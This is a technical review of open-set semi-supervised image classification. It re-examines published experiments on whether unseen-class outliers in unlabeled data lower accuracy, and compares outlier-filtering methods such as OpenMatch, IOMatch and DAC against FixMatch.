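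Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, confidence, entropy, energy and similar scores accepted more than 60% of outliers on average at cut-offs that accept 95% of inliers. The scores also often rejected inliers. Photographs that show objects from several ImageNet classes are inliers but have high uncertainty, and the scores separated them from outliers with an AUROC of only about 60%. Measuring distance between features didn't solve the problem. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and the distance score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

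They object that disagreement measures uncertainty about the model's parameters, which shrinks as seen-class data grows. They trained a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that averaged over many plausible settings of its last layer. With more training data, the settings converged and outlier detection got worse. This counts against ordinary ensembles more than against DAC, whose heads train on the outliers with a loss that makes the heads disagree. But that loss can only create disagreement where the features allow it.

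A semi-supervised learner doesn't need perfect detection, however. In the pool of 1,000, outliers passed the threshold at two thirds of the inliers' rate. Cutting that to half the inliers' rate would raise the share of correct labels from 66% to 71%. A repaired score can therefore help even if it misses most foxes, provided it doesn't reject too many inliers.

The outliers hardest to detect are those most like the seen classes. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) attribute high confidence on these outliers to overlap between their features and those of the seen classes. They slightly change the network's parameters several times, measure how much its predictions vary, and pass the result to a separately trained detector. This can detect a fox that the network only narrowly classifies as a cat. But if the fox's features lie in the middle of the cats' features, the parameter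 changes will affect predictions for the fox and the cats alike.

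## Do unseen classes lower accuracy by themselves?

If outliers do little harm, a filter that also discards inliers is not worth using. The belief that outliers do harm comes largely from a 2018 experiment by Oliver and colleagues. Their task was to classify animals, with 400 labels per class. The unlabeled images always came from four classes, and they varied how many of those were vehicles instead of animals. The mismatch was 25% with one vehicle class and 100% with four.

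All the methods Oliver and colleagues tried did worse as the mismatch grew, and at some levels of mismatch the error was higher than for a model trained on the labels alone. The same methods with the same settings had beaten the labels-only model on the ordinary task, where all ten classes have labels. With 4,000 labels, the error on that task was 20.3% for the labels-only model, 17.8% for pseudo-labeling and 13.9% for VAT. Oliver and colleagues did not retune the settings for the mismatched pools, and they acknowledge that doing so might have narrowed the gap.

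### When outliers replace inliers

Each vehicle class in this experiment replaced an animal class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so going from no vehicle classes to four added as many as 20,000 outliers and removed as many as 20,000 inliers. Either change could have raised the error. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, make this objection to earlier work on unseen classes in general. They propose adding outliers while keeping the number of inliers constant. The table compares the two designs, starting from 20,000 inliers.

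| Outlier share | Fixed pool size: inliers / outliers | Fixed inliers: inliers / outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20,000 / 0 | 20,000 / 0 |
| 50% | 10,000 / 10,000 | 20,000 / 20,000 |
| 80% | 4,000 / 16,000 | 20,000 / 80,000 |

The objection is right about the trend, but it doesn't explain why some models did worse than the labeled-only model. That model uses no unlabeled inliers, so a lack of them can't explain why another model does worse. In the UASD experiments, for example, training with hard pseudo-labels on a pool of only vehicles did worse than training on the labels alone. The 2018 design has a remaining complication, because its pool never contained all six animals. With two vehicle classes, the pool contained only two of the animals, which could have pulled the classifier towards those two.

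The older design is still useful for someone who collects a fixed number of images from the internet, since more outliers then mean fewer inliers. He and colleagues accept that a pool of fixed size is closer to this situation. Keeping the inliers constant is the right design for deciding whether to clean an existing pool, because a perfect filter would remove the outliers and leave the inliers unchanged.

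### The test with a constant number of inliers

He and colleagues used five CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, car, bird, cat and deer) as seen classes and the other five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) as unseen ones. They gave the classifier 100 labels in total and averaged three runs. The code for the experiments, published by rundohe as *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on SSL Model*, uses 20% of the 25,000 available seen-class images, so the pool had 5,000 seen-class images and between 0 and 25,000 unseen-class ones (up to 83% of the pool). The table gives seen-class accuracy for nine of the 15 methods.

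| Method | No outliers | 5,000 outliers | 12,500 outliers | 25,000 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 61.7% | 61.7% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Pseudo-labeling | 67.7% | 66.8% | 66.0% | 65.4% |
| VAT | 71.0% | 67.7% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 54.7% | 51.4% | 36.5% |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 71.7% | 70.4% | 63.8% |
| FreeMatch | 76.0% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 44.0% |
| MTC | 77.2% | 74.3% | 72.3% | 69.2% |
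| OpenMatch | 71.3% | 60.6% | 59.5% | 47.3% |
| Fix-A-Step | 66.2% | 63.4% | 58.2% | 50.9% |
| UASD | 61.8% | 61.9% | 61.6% | 61.8% |

He and colleagues write in their abstract that unseen classes do not necessarily impair these models and may even improve them. In their own results, however, 13 of the 15 methods were less accurate with 25,000 outliers than with none, and six of the methods did worse than training on the labeled data alone. FreeMatch lost 32 points and OpenMatch lost 24, well above the variation between runs, which reached 6 and 7.5 points respectively.

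Only UASD and ICT, which trains on blends of unlabeled images, lost no accuracy. Both stayed within half a point of training on the labels alone, even when the pool had no outliers, so they gained nothing from the inliers. He and colleagues call a method robust if its accuracy hardly falls as outliers increase. They fit the line Acc(r) = R·r + b, where r is the share of the available outliers in the pool, and on CIFAR-10 they count a method as robust if its slope R is −0.02 or higher. A method that ignores its unlabeled data scores very well by this measure. Plain pseudo-labeling, with a slope of −0.020, is a better example of robustness because it stayed about four points above training on the labels alone throughout.

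On CIFAR-100, with 50 seen classes and 1,000 labels, the labels alone gave 42.2%. The best methods reached 45.5% without outliers. With 25,000 outliers, no method matched the labels alone, and FixMatch had fallen from 44.1% to 17.6%. One method rose, from 38.0% to 39.6%, but it was below the baseline at both ends. Results in other settings varied:

| Data | What adding all the outliers did |
|---|---|
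| ImageNet-100 | FixMatch fell from 28.2% to 25.4%. Most other methods changed by less than two points |
| Photographs of bird species | FlexMatch fell from 52.9% to 41.3%, FixMatch only from 50.0% to 49.4% |
| Forest cover, in tables of measurements | Every method changed by less than two points |
| Letter recognition, also in tables | FixMatch fell from 74.0% to 68.8%, MTC from 70.6% to 51.2% |
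| News articles | Accuracy jumped up and down. FixMatch had 85.2%, 76.5%, 88.2% and finally 90.3% |

The ImageNet-100 figures are weak evidence that outliers are harmless on larger data. Even without outliers, OpenMatch scored 5.2% and MTC 9.4%, so those methods had barely trained, and no method got above 30%. The news results are too erratic to show a trend in either direction.

### Separating the two effects

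He and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, varying the number of inliers while keeping the number of outliers constant. That constant was almost certainly 5,000, because every method's result with 5,000 inliers is within a point of its result with 5,000 outliers in the main table. Together, the two experiments separate the effect of adding outliers from the effect of removing inliers, which the older design mixes.

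| Method | 5,000 inliers, no outliers | 5,000 of each | Only 5,000 outliers | 25,000 inliers, 5,000 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labeling | 67.7% | 66.8% | 65.3% | 67.5% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 54.7% | 41.9% | 60.3% |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 75.6% |
| FreeMatch | 76.0% | 72.3% | 48.8% | 72.5% |
| MTC | 77.2% | 74.3% | 68.9% | 77.2% |
| OpenMatch | 71.3% | 60.6% | 55.5% | 64.8% |

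If the pool were fixed at 5,000 images, raising the outlier share from 0% to 100% would move accuracy from the first column of results to the third. FlexMatch would lose 14.4 points, 5.3 from adding the outliers and 9.1 from removing the inliers. For FreeMatch, the two losses are 3.7 and 23.5 points. OpenMatch is the exception, losing about twice as much from the added outliers as from the missing inliers. For most methods, then, the older design did overstate the harm from outliers.

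The change in accuracy attributed to outliers, however, depends on whether the inliers are removed before the outliers are added. Removing the inliers first leaves only the labeled data, which gives 61.7% accuracy. Adding 5,000 outliers then lowers FreeMatch's accuracy by 12.9 points instead of 3.7, and raises FlexMatch's by about one point. Inliers seem to protect FreeMatch from the outliers, probably because they keep supplying correct pseudo-labels. The damage from a given number of outliers therefore varies, so a single experiment cannot establish it, and it should be largest when there are few inliers.

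The column with only outliers also contains the best evidence in these experiments that unseen classes can help. With no unlabeled inliers, pseudo-labeling beat training on the labeled images alone by 3.6 points, and MTC beat the same baseline by 7.2. The outliers may have taught the network useful features. But MTC trains its classifier with MixMatch, which also blends labeled images with one another, and that could improve the classifier even if the unlabeled images contributed nothing.

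He and colleagues found a clearer benefit from outliers for two methods built for open-world learning, which sort outliers into new classes. As the outliers grew from 5,000 to 25,000, seen-class accuracy rose from 51.2% to 68.2% for ORCA and from 50.2% to 72.9% for SORL. Both methods were less accurate than training on the labeled data alone at 5,000 outliers, but more accurate at 25,000. Like the results for an extra "none of these" class, this suggests that wrong labels cause the harm, not the images themselves. There are no results for either method without outliers, so the gain over a clean pool is unknown.

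### Why FixMatch only matched the labels alone

FixMatch's row is hard to trust because the method gained nothing from 5,000 inliers. It scored 61.2% with them and 61.7% with the labels alone. FlexMatch, which differs from FixMatch mainly in its thresholds, reached 77.0% with the same pool, so the inliers can raise accuracy a lot. FixMatch didn't improve with a larger pool either, scoring only 60.3% with 25,000 inliers and 5,000 outliers. On the animal task with vehicles in the pool, Li and colleagues got 92.9% from FixMatch with 25 labels per class.

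The fixed threshold may be part of the cause. After training on 100 labels, a network may be confident about only one or two easy classes. Those classes then receive most of the pseudo-labels, and the predictions drift towards them. He et al. blame the fixed threshold for FixMatch's sensitivity to outliers. But a fixed threshold can work with far fewer labels. With four labels per animal class, Li et al. got 81.6% accuracy with FixMatch and 73.3% with FlexMatch.

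The network is another possible explanation. He and colleagues used ResNet50, which is much larger than the Wide ResNet used in most CIFAR experiments and was designed for larger images. They ran all methods in one software toolkit, and settings that suit one method may not suit another. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, they report the variation between runs for every method except FixMatch, which had the second-largest drop.

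An odd result with handwritten digits supports the same conclusion. Adding 5,000 images of a single MNIST digit to the unlabeled data raised FixMatch's accuracy from 61.2% to about 70%, whichever digit it was. Digits contain no information about birds or deer, so the gain probably came from something else. FixMatch divides its loss on unlabeled images by the full batch size, so if half of those images are digits that contribute little to the loss, the pseudo-labels on inliers count about half as much. That would help if the pseudo-labels were doing harm.

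FixMatch's 25-point drop is therefore weak evidence that outliers hurt a well-trained model, and the rise with digits is equally weak evidence that they help. The results for FlexMatch, FreeMatch and MTC are more informative, because each method beat training on the labels alone by at least 14 points when the pool was clean. With 25,000 outliers in the pool, their accuracy fell by 13, 32 and 8 points, respectively.

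### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

FlexMatch counts how many unlabeled images pass the threshold for each class and lowers the threshold for classes that receive few. Outliers can distort these counts. Suppose each of six animal classes has 3,000 confident images, so that all six thresholds are at 0.95. If 3,000 trucks are then confidently classified as horses, "horse" has 6,000. In a simplified version of the rule, where thresholds are proportional to the counts, the threshold for each of the other five classes would drop to 0.475. Animals classified with less confidence would then get pseudo-labels, and so would any vehicle that scored 0.5 for "bird". FreeMatch ties its thresholds to the average confidence on unlabeled images, which low-confidence predictions on outliers can reduce.

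The evidence is mixed on whether outliers lower accuracy more with adaptive thresholds, as this mechanism suggests they should. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, from adding the largest number of outliers tested while keeping the inliers constant. In the last row, from the *C-Score* experiments by Chen and colleagues, all ten CIFAR-10 classes are seen.

| Data | Inliers / added outliers | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch |
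|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 seen classes (He and colleagues) | 5,000 / 25,000 | −24.7 | −13.2 | −32.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 seen classes (He and colleagues) | 5,000 / 25,000 | −26.5 | −12.6 | −10.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 seen classes (Chen and colleagues) | 50,000 / 50,000 from CIFAR-100 | −8.8 | −14.9 | not tested |

FlexMatch lost about half as much accuracy as FixMatch in both tests by He and colleagues, but considerably more than FixMatch in the *C-Score* test. The *C-Score* test, in the last row, is the better comparison because FixMatch trained properly there, reaching 71.3% with 40 labels and a clean pool. On the bird photographs, FlexMatch and FreeMatch also lost 10 to 12 points, while FixMatch lost less than one. Li and colleagues found FlexMatch well behind FixMatch on the animal task with vehicles in the pool, at 86.4% against 92.9%, although FreeMatch was close at 92.3%.

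Adaptive thresholds may still give higher accuracy than a fixed threshold. In the *C-Score* test, FlexMatch reached 64.3% accuracy with the outliers added, and FixMatch reached 62.5%. FlexMatch lost more accuracy than FixMatch, but most of what it lost was part of its eight-point lead on clean data.

### Near and far outliers

He and colleagues also compared outliers from other CIFAR-10 classes (near) with MNIST digits (far). Each pool had 5,000 inliers and 5,000 images of one unseen class or one digit. The table shows their results averaged over five unseen classes and five digits.

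| Method | No outliers | One near class | One digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labeling | 67.7% | 64.9% | 62.0% |
| VAT | 71.0% | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 58.2% | 69.7% |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| FreeMatch | 76.0% | 65.4% | 63.8% |
| MTC | 77.2% | 69.9% | 60.3% |
| OpenMatch | 71.3% | 60.8% | 59.7% |

All of these methods except FixMatch were less accurate with digits as the unseen classes than with other animals and vehicles, and four of them were less accurate than training on the labeled data alone. He and colleagues conclude that outliers do less damage the closer they are to the seen classes. They also say that models are more robust when outliers are far from the seen classes, but there they measure robustness by how much accuracy varies from one digit to another. FlexMatch's accuracy varies little because every digit lowers it by 15 points or more.

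The *C-Score* experiments, with 50,000 inliers and as many outliers, gave nearly the opposite result.

| Added images | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| STL-10 (near) | 63.4% | 68.4% |
| House numbers (far) | 70.5% | 69.4% |

FixMatch also reached 67.8% accuracy with MNIST digits and 69.0% with random noise, both within the variation between runs. Near outliers lowered its accuracy by eight or nine points. FlexMatch lost ten points even with house numbers, so the confidence threshold did not make far outliers harmless for every method. STL-10 is a doubtful choice of outlier, because nine of its ten labeled classes are also CIFAR-10 classes. Many of its images probably have a correct label among the seen classes, and the drop in accuracy may come from the different style of the photographs.

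Batch normalization may explain part of the disagreement, since Zhao and colleagues found that far outliers hurt VAT only in networks that use it. VAT's 14-point drop with digits in the tests by He and colleagues fits this pattern. But the *C-Score* network also uses batch normalization, so the difference would have to lie in how each implementation computes its statistics. The digits were also uniform, with 5,000 images of one digit against 5,000 varied photographs, which would shift the statistics in one direction.

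Chen and colleagues also measured how often outliers passed the threshold relative to inliers, which is the ratio b/a from the earlier calculation. For FixMatch with CIFAR-100 images, it was only 0.022 at the end of training. With equal numbers of inliers and outliers, about 2% of the accepted labels would belong to outliers, which seems too few to explain the nine-point drop in accuracy. Outliers may have passed more often earlier in training, or they may have acted through the batch statistics. On the animal task, the figures from Fan and colleagues imply a ratio slightly above one, but their classifier still reached 91.65%. So the share of outliers among the accepted labels poorly predicts how much they lower accuracy.

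The variety of outliers also affects accuracy, though FlexMatch and FixMatch responded in opposite ways. When He and colleagues kept the number of outliers at 5,000 but drew them from more classes, FlexMatch rose from 65.8% with trucks alone to 71.5% with all five unseen classes. One large group of similar outliers can add many pseudo-labels to a single seen class, while a mixture would spread them across classes. FixMatch fell from 71.0% with trucks alone to 54.7% with all five. Trucks resemble cars, which were a seen class, so they may have served as useful extra examples, but FixMatch reached only 50.4% with 5,000 frogs.

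### The earlier test by Li and colleagues

He and colleagues say they were the first to point out the flaw in earlier evaluations. Li and colleagues had already avoided it in 2023, in the experiment that motivates *IOMatch*. They compared a pool containing only seen classes with the same pool plus outliers. On CIFAR-100 with 50 seen classes, they used about 25,000 inliers, with or without 25,000 outliers.

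| Method | 4 labels per class: clean / with outliers | 25 labels per class: clean / with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 45.6% / 43.9% | 72.7% / 68.9% |
| SimMatch | 51.8% / 50.0% | 73.7% / 69.7% |
| OpenMatch | 39.2% / 37.6% | 67.8% / 66.5% |
| IOMatch | 55.9% / 56.1% | 73.3% / 69.8% |

Outliers lowered accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons, by one to four points. FixMatch lost far more, 10.9 points, in tests by He and colleagues on CIFAR-100, where the pool also had equal numbers of inliers and outliers. Li and colleagues had five times as many inliers as He and colleagues, and they put the seen and unseen classes in different broad groups, which makes the outliers less like the inliers. They also report the best epoch of each run, which can hide damage that builds up late in training.

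The four-label results probably come from one run each. FixMatch has 43.9% here but averages 48.9% over three runs in the main results, with a standard deviation of five points. The losses of under two points with four labels could therefore be noise, but the losses of nearly four points with 25 labels are much larger than the usual variation of about one point.

### Why removing outliers could also lower accuracy

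Fan and colleagues tried a perfect filter on the animal task, and it lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. This seems to contradict the tests that held the inliers constant, but the experiments differ in many ways.

| | Fan and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Seen classes | Six animals | Airplane, car, bird, cat, deer |
| Unseen classes | Four vehicles | Dog, frog, horse, ship, truck |
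| Labels | 25 per class | 100 in total |
| Unlabeled inliers | About 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Unlabeled outliers | About 20,000 | 0 to 25,000 |
| Network | Wide ResNet | ResNet50 |
| Clean comparison | Outliers stay in the pool but get no pseudo-labels | Outliers are absent from the pool |

The class split probably matters a great deal. In He and colleagues' tests, dogs lie close to the boundary around "cat", horses to "deer", and trucks to "car". In Fan and colleagues' animal task, no vehicle looks much like any animal. The proportion of inliers matters as well. Fan and colleagues had three inliers for every two outliers, while He and colleagues had up to five outliers for every inlier. Tuning also differed, because Fan and colleagues used FixMatch's settings with a network on which it works well, so their classifier started from much better pseudo-labels.

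The last row of the table may be enough to reconcile the findings. Fan and colleagues removed the outliers' pseudo-labels but left the outliers in the pool. The outliers still passed through the network, where they could affect batch normalization, and they still trained the outlier detector. The experiment therefore tested whether to train on outliers' pseudo-labels when outliers are in the pool, while He and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested whether outliers should be in the pool at all. The presence of outliers could lower accuracy, and training on their pseudo-labels could then recover some of the loss.

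### An experiment that could settle the question

No published test combines the two comparisons. Combining them would require training the same tuned model under at least four conditions, with the same labels and inliers each time.

| Condition | Outliers in the pool | Outlier pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | Yes | Removed with the true labels |
| C | Yes | Kept if confident |
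| D | Yes, with separate batch statistics | Removed with the true labels |

The difference between A and B would show how outliers affect accuracy merely by passing through the network, and D would show how much of that effect comes from batch normalization. The difference between B and C would show whether the wrong labels help or hurt. In all four conditions, the unlabeled loss should be an average over the accepted inliers, plus a separate term for outliers in C, so that removing outliers doesn't change the weight of the inliers.

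The test would need at least two class splits, one with animals against vehicles and one with similar classes on both sides. It would also need several ratios of outliers to inliers, because the results above suggest that the sign of the effect can depend on both the split and the ratio. If C beat B for vehicles but lost to it for dogs and horses, the conflicting findings would each be correct for their own data. The comparisons are meaningful only if FixMatch clearly beats training on the labels alone in condition A.

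Experiments with fewer labels need more runs. For FixMatch on the animal task, Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.8 points with 25 labels per class and 6.6 points with four. With 25 labels per class, five runs per condition would give a standard error of about half a point for the difference between two conditions, which is small enough to confirm or rule out a gap of 3.4 points. With four labels per class, reducing the standard error to even one point would take almost 90 independent runs per condition, though using the same labels in every condition should reduce that number.

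## Can an outlier detector be learned from a handful of labels?

Even if unseen classes lower accuracy, a filter helps only if it can recognize them. It has to learn the seen classes from the labeled images, and semi-supervised learning matters most when labels are scarce. On the animal task with five labels per class, the filter must recognize about 5,000 unlabeled frogs from five examples.

### Over-rejection

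Over-rejection means discarding many inliers as outliers. Kong and colleagues trace it to most filters' assumption that a model trained on the labeled images will be confident about new images of the same classes and uncertain about everything else. This holds only if the model generalizes from its labels. Five photographs are too few to establish which features define a frog, so a model that fits them perfectly can still be uncertain about most other frogs. Its predictions are then about as uncertain for inliers as for outliers, and the filter discards both.

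OpenMatch's one-vs-all classifiers are especially prone to mistaking unusual members of known classes for outliers, because their probabilities can all be low at once. Suppose all the labeled frogs are green and the pool contains a brown one. The softmax classifier may still label it "frog" because the image resembles the other animals even less. But if the one-vs-all classifier for "frog" gives it a probability of 0.4, OpenMatch treats it as an outlier.

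The error then reinforces itself. Entropy minimization pushes the 0.4 towards 0, and the FixMatch loss leaves the image out, so the model doesn't learn that frogs can be brown. OpenMatch also trains for ten epochs of 1,024 steps, with 64 labeled images per step, before it first tests the pool. With 150 labels, the network has by then processed each labeled image about 4,400 times and has probably memorized them all.

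An outlier detector can fail abruptly when labels are scarce. In Fan and colleagues' runs on the animal task, halving the labels from 50 to 25 per class cut OpenMatch's accuracy from 91.31% to 54.88%, while SSB still reached 91.74%. OpenMatch's AUROC fell from 99.4% to 62.5% for vehicles, and for outliers from other datasets it fell from 92.4% to 44.2%, which is worse than chance.

Over-rejection probably caused some of this poor detection. In the filter comparison by Fan and colleagues, the tuned cut-off accepted far more inliers and raised the AUROC from 57.7% to 87.9%, although the size of the gain is uncertain because the figures for that filter are doubtful. The tuning also required the true labels of the pool, which a user doesn't have.

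### Thirteen methods in one codebase

Kong and colleagues compared DAC with 12 other methods in USB, a shared toolkit for semi-supervised learning, using the same network, data splits and random seeds for each. The table gives seen-class accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. "Best standard method" is the highest result among FixMatch and four other methods that ignore outliers.

| Seen / unseen classes | Labels per class | Labels alone | FixMatch | Best standard method | OpenMatch | SSB | IOMatch | DAC |
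|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 5 | 26.8 | 85.6 | 86.9 | 47.3 | 76.3 | 90.1 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 10 | 30.4 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 53.7 | 77.8 | 91.1 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 25 | 34.5 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 61.8 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 / 80 | 5 | 26.6 | 46.9 | 52.3 | 45.9 | 43.2 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 / 80 | 25 | 44.9 | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
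| CIFAR-100, 50 / 50 | 5 | 23.5 | 50.4 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 42.4 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 / 50 | 25 | 45.1 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 68.0 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 13 | 30.1 | 72.7 | 82.7 | 55.8 | 54.9 | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 65 | 55.8 | 87.7 | 91.3 | 63.5 | 85.2 | 91.3 | 92.1 |

On the animal task, OpenMatch is 38 points behind FixMatch with five labels per class and still 31 points behind with 25. On CIFAR-100, the two are within two points of each other. One reason may be that unlabeled data helps less there, so discarding inliers loses less accuracy. FixMatch adds 59 points to the labels-only accuracy on the animal task with five labels per class, but only 20 on CIFAR-100 with 20 seen classes. On ImageNet-30, the gap between OpenMatch and FixMatch grows from 17 to 24 points when the number of labels rises fivefold, which scarce labels can't explain.

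With five labels per class on the animal task, SSB is nine points behind FixMatch even though its classifier selects images by the same rule, so over-rejection doesn't explain SSB's results either. The detector's losses may have disturbed the features it shares with the classifier, or SSB's settings may not have suited the new codebase. Fan and colleagues trained SSB for 512 epochs and switched on the detector at epoch 475. Kong and colleagues trained for 256 epochs on CIFAR, so they can't have used the same schedule.

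IOMatch and DAC avoid the collapse. IOMatch still trains the shared features on images it identifies as likely outliers, and DAC gives them less weight instead of discarding them. With the fewest labels, both beat FixMatch by four to twelve points, but they beat the best standard method by only one to three. With the most labels, their lead over the best standard method is about one point or less. This comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the best standard method changes from row to row and a user wouldn't know which to pick.

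Kong and colleagues also used Semi-iNat-2021, a more realistic collection of wildlife photographs. It has 9,721 labeled images of 810 species, about 12 per species, and 313,248 unlabeled images that include many other species. Trained from scratch, a model using only the labeled images reached 12.10% accuracy and OpenMatch reached 12.21%, so OpenMatch gained almost nothing from the unlabeled images. FixMatch reached 13.86%, SimMatch 16.96% and DAC 17.65%.

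### What the detectors add

Seen-class accuracy doesn't include the detector's decisions at test time, so it can be high even when the detector rejects too many seen-class examples. Balanced open-set accuracy includes those decisions and counts all outliers as one extra class. The last column shows the balanced open-set accuracy DAC would get if it never flagged an outlier, which is K/(K + 1) times its seen-class accuracy for K seen classes.

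| Seen / unseen classes | Labels per class | OpenMatch | SSB | IOMatch | DAC | DAC, never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 5 | 14.1 | 65.3 | 74.8 | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 10 | 14.5 | 66.7 | 75.1 | 71.5 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 25 | 19.8 | 72.6 | 79.0 | 75.1 | 80.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 / 80 | 5 | 12.8 | 41.1 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 / 80 | 25 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
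| CIFAR-100, 50 / 50 | 5 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 50.4 | 53.4 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 / 50 | 25 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 61.6 | 66.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 13 | 12.8 | 52.2 | 70.3 | 74.3 | 80.4 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 65 | 15.6 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 88.7 | 87.7 |

On the animal task, OpenMatch scores 14.1% with five labels per class and 14.5% with ten. Labeling every image an outlier would score 14.3%, so OpenMatch is probably doing that for nearly all of them.

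These scores also cap the share of inliers that a model can both accept and classify correctly. Average recall on the K seen classes can be at most (K + 1)/K times the balanced accuracy, and it reaches that limit only if the model catches no outliers. For OpenMatch on CIFAR-100 with 20 seen classes and five labels per class, the limit is 21/20 × 12.8%, or 13.4%. The classifier alone labels 45.9% of inliers correctly, so the detector rejects at least 70% of the inliers that the classifier would get right. Seen-class accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, since OpenMatch's is only a point below FixMatch's in this setting.

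DAC detects outliers far better than OpenMatch, but flagging them lowers its balanced accuracy in seven of the nine rows. Flagging makes no difference in one row and adds one point on ImageNet-30 with 65 labels per class. With few labels, even a good detector seems to reject enough inliers to cancel its gains on outliers in balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy gives outliers little weight, so someone who considers a missed outlier a serious error may still prefer to flag them.

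### The FixMatch that OpenMatch beat

OpenMatch beat FixMatch by wide margins when Saito and colleagues introduced it in 2021. But on the animal task, their FixMatch had an error of 29.8%, while the one Kong and colleagues trained had an error of 7.6% with a quarter of the labels. Fan and colleagues ran OpenMatch and FixMatch with 50 labels per class on the same class splits, which helps to locate the difference. The table gives seen-class accuracy.

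| Seen / unseen classes | FixMatch, 2021 | FixMatch, 2023 | OpenMatch, 2021 | OpenMatch, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 56.8% | 91.3% | 89.6% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 55 / 45 | 64.6% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 58.8% | 67.1% | 66.6% | 66.9% |

OpenMatch's 2023 results are within two points of its earlier ones, but FixMatch did 8 to 35 points better in 2023 than before. This eliminates OpenMatch's earlier lead of 33 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 8 on CIFAR-100.

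Saito and colleagues built both methods on a public reimplementation of FixMatch, which they say reproduces the original results well. To save computing time, they shortened training to 512 epochs and used two unlabeled images per labeled one instead of seven. Fan and colleagues also trained for 512 epochs, so training length doesn't explain the gap. Kong and colleagues trained for half as many steps and still got much better results from FixMatch, but they used seven unlabeled images per labeled one.

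| | Saito and colleagues | Kong and colleagues, CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 524,288 | 262,144 |
| Unlabeled images per step | 128 | 448 |
| Unlabeled images processed in all | 67 million | 117 million |

The batch ratio is therefore the most likely cause among the known differences. A low ratio may hurt OpenMatch less because OpenMatch applies its FixMatch loss only to images the detector has accepted. A random batch of 128 images from the animal task's pool would include about 50 vehicles. But going from 128 to 448 images seems a small change to cause a 35-point gap, and details of the code may matter too. Running FixMatch in the 2021 code with only the ratio changed would show how much of the gap the ratio explains.

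Saito and colleagues used the same shortened settings for both methods. This is fair in one sense, but the same settings can suit one method much better than another, so the comparison doesn't show how well each method can perform. Oliver and colleagues found a similar problem with labeled-only baselines in 2018. Two earlier groups had reported errors of 34.85% and 20.66% for ostensibly the same model on the same task.

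Filtering therefore doesn't beat a well-run FixMatch on seen classes. With 50 labels per class the two are about equal, and on the animal task FixMatch is far ahead with 25 or fewer. OpenMatch is still better at detecting outliers with 50 labels per class. In Fan and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-100 with 55 seen classes, its AUROC was 82.8%, compared with 66.0% for FixMatch's confidence.

### Re-runs in 2025 and 2026

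Other groups have confirmed OpenMatch's collapse on the animal task. Chen and colleagues reran many of the same methods in USB for their 2026 work on gradients, using Kong and colleagues' class splits. The table compares results from four groups on the animal task with 25 labels per class, and from three groups on ImageNet-30 with 5% of images labeled.

| | Fan and colleagues, 2023 | Li and colleagues, 2023 | Kong and colleagues, 2025 | Chen and colleagues, 2026 |
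|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 92.9% | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| OpenMatch, CIFAR-10 | 54.9% | 66.3% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| FixMatch, ImageNet-30 | 90.3% | – | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| OpenMatch, ImageNet-30 | 78.8% | – | 63.5% | 86.7% |

Across the groups' runs, FixMatch's results vary by no more than three points on each dataset, while OpenMatch's vary by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 23 on ImageNet-30. Even so, OpenMatch is at least 26 points behind FixMatch on CIFAR-10 in every group's runs. On ImageNet-30, Kong and colleagues report a 24-point gap and Chen and colleagues a two-point gap. Both groups used the same toolkit, so a shared codebase isn't enough to make results comparable. Kong and colleagues took each competing method's settings from its original paper, whereas Chen and colleagues tuned those settings on a validation split.

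Tuning also affects the ranking of the best methods. Kong and colleagues tuned all of DAC's settings on one of the tasks in their comparison, CIFAR-100 with 50 seen classes and ten labels per class. They suggest this is why DAC has lower balanced accuracy than IOMatch on CIFAR-10. This tuning also gave DAC an advantage over rivals that kept their published settings.

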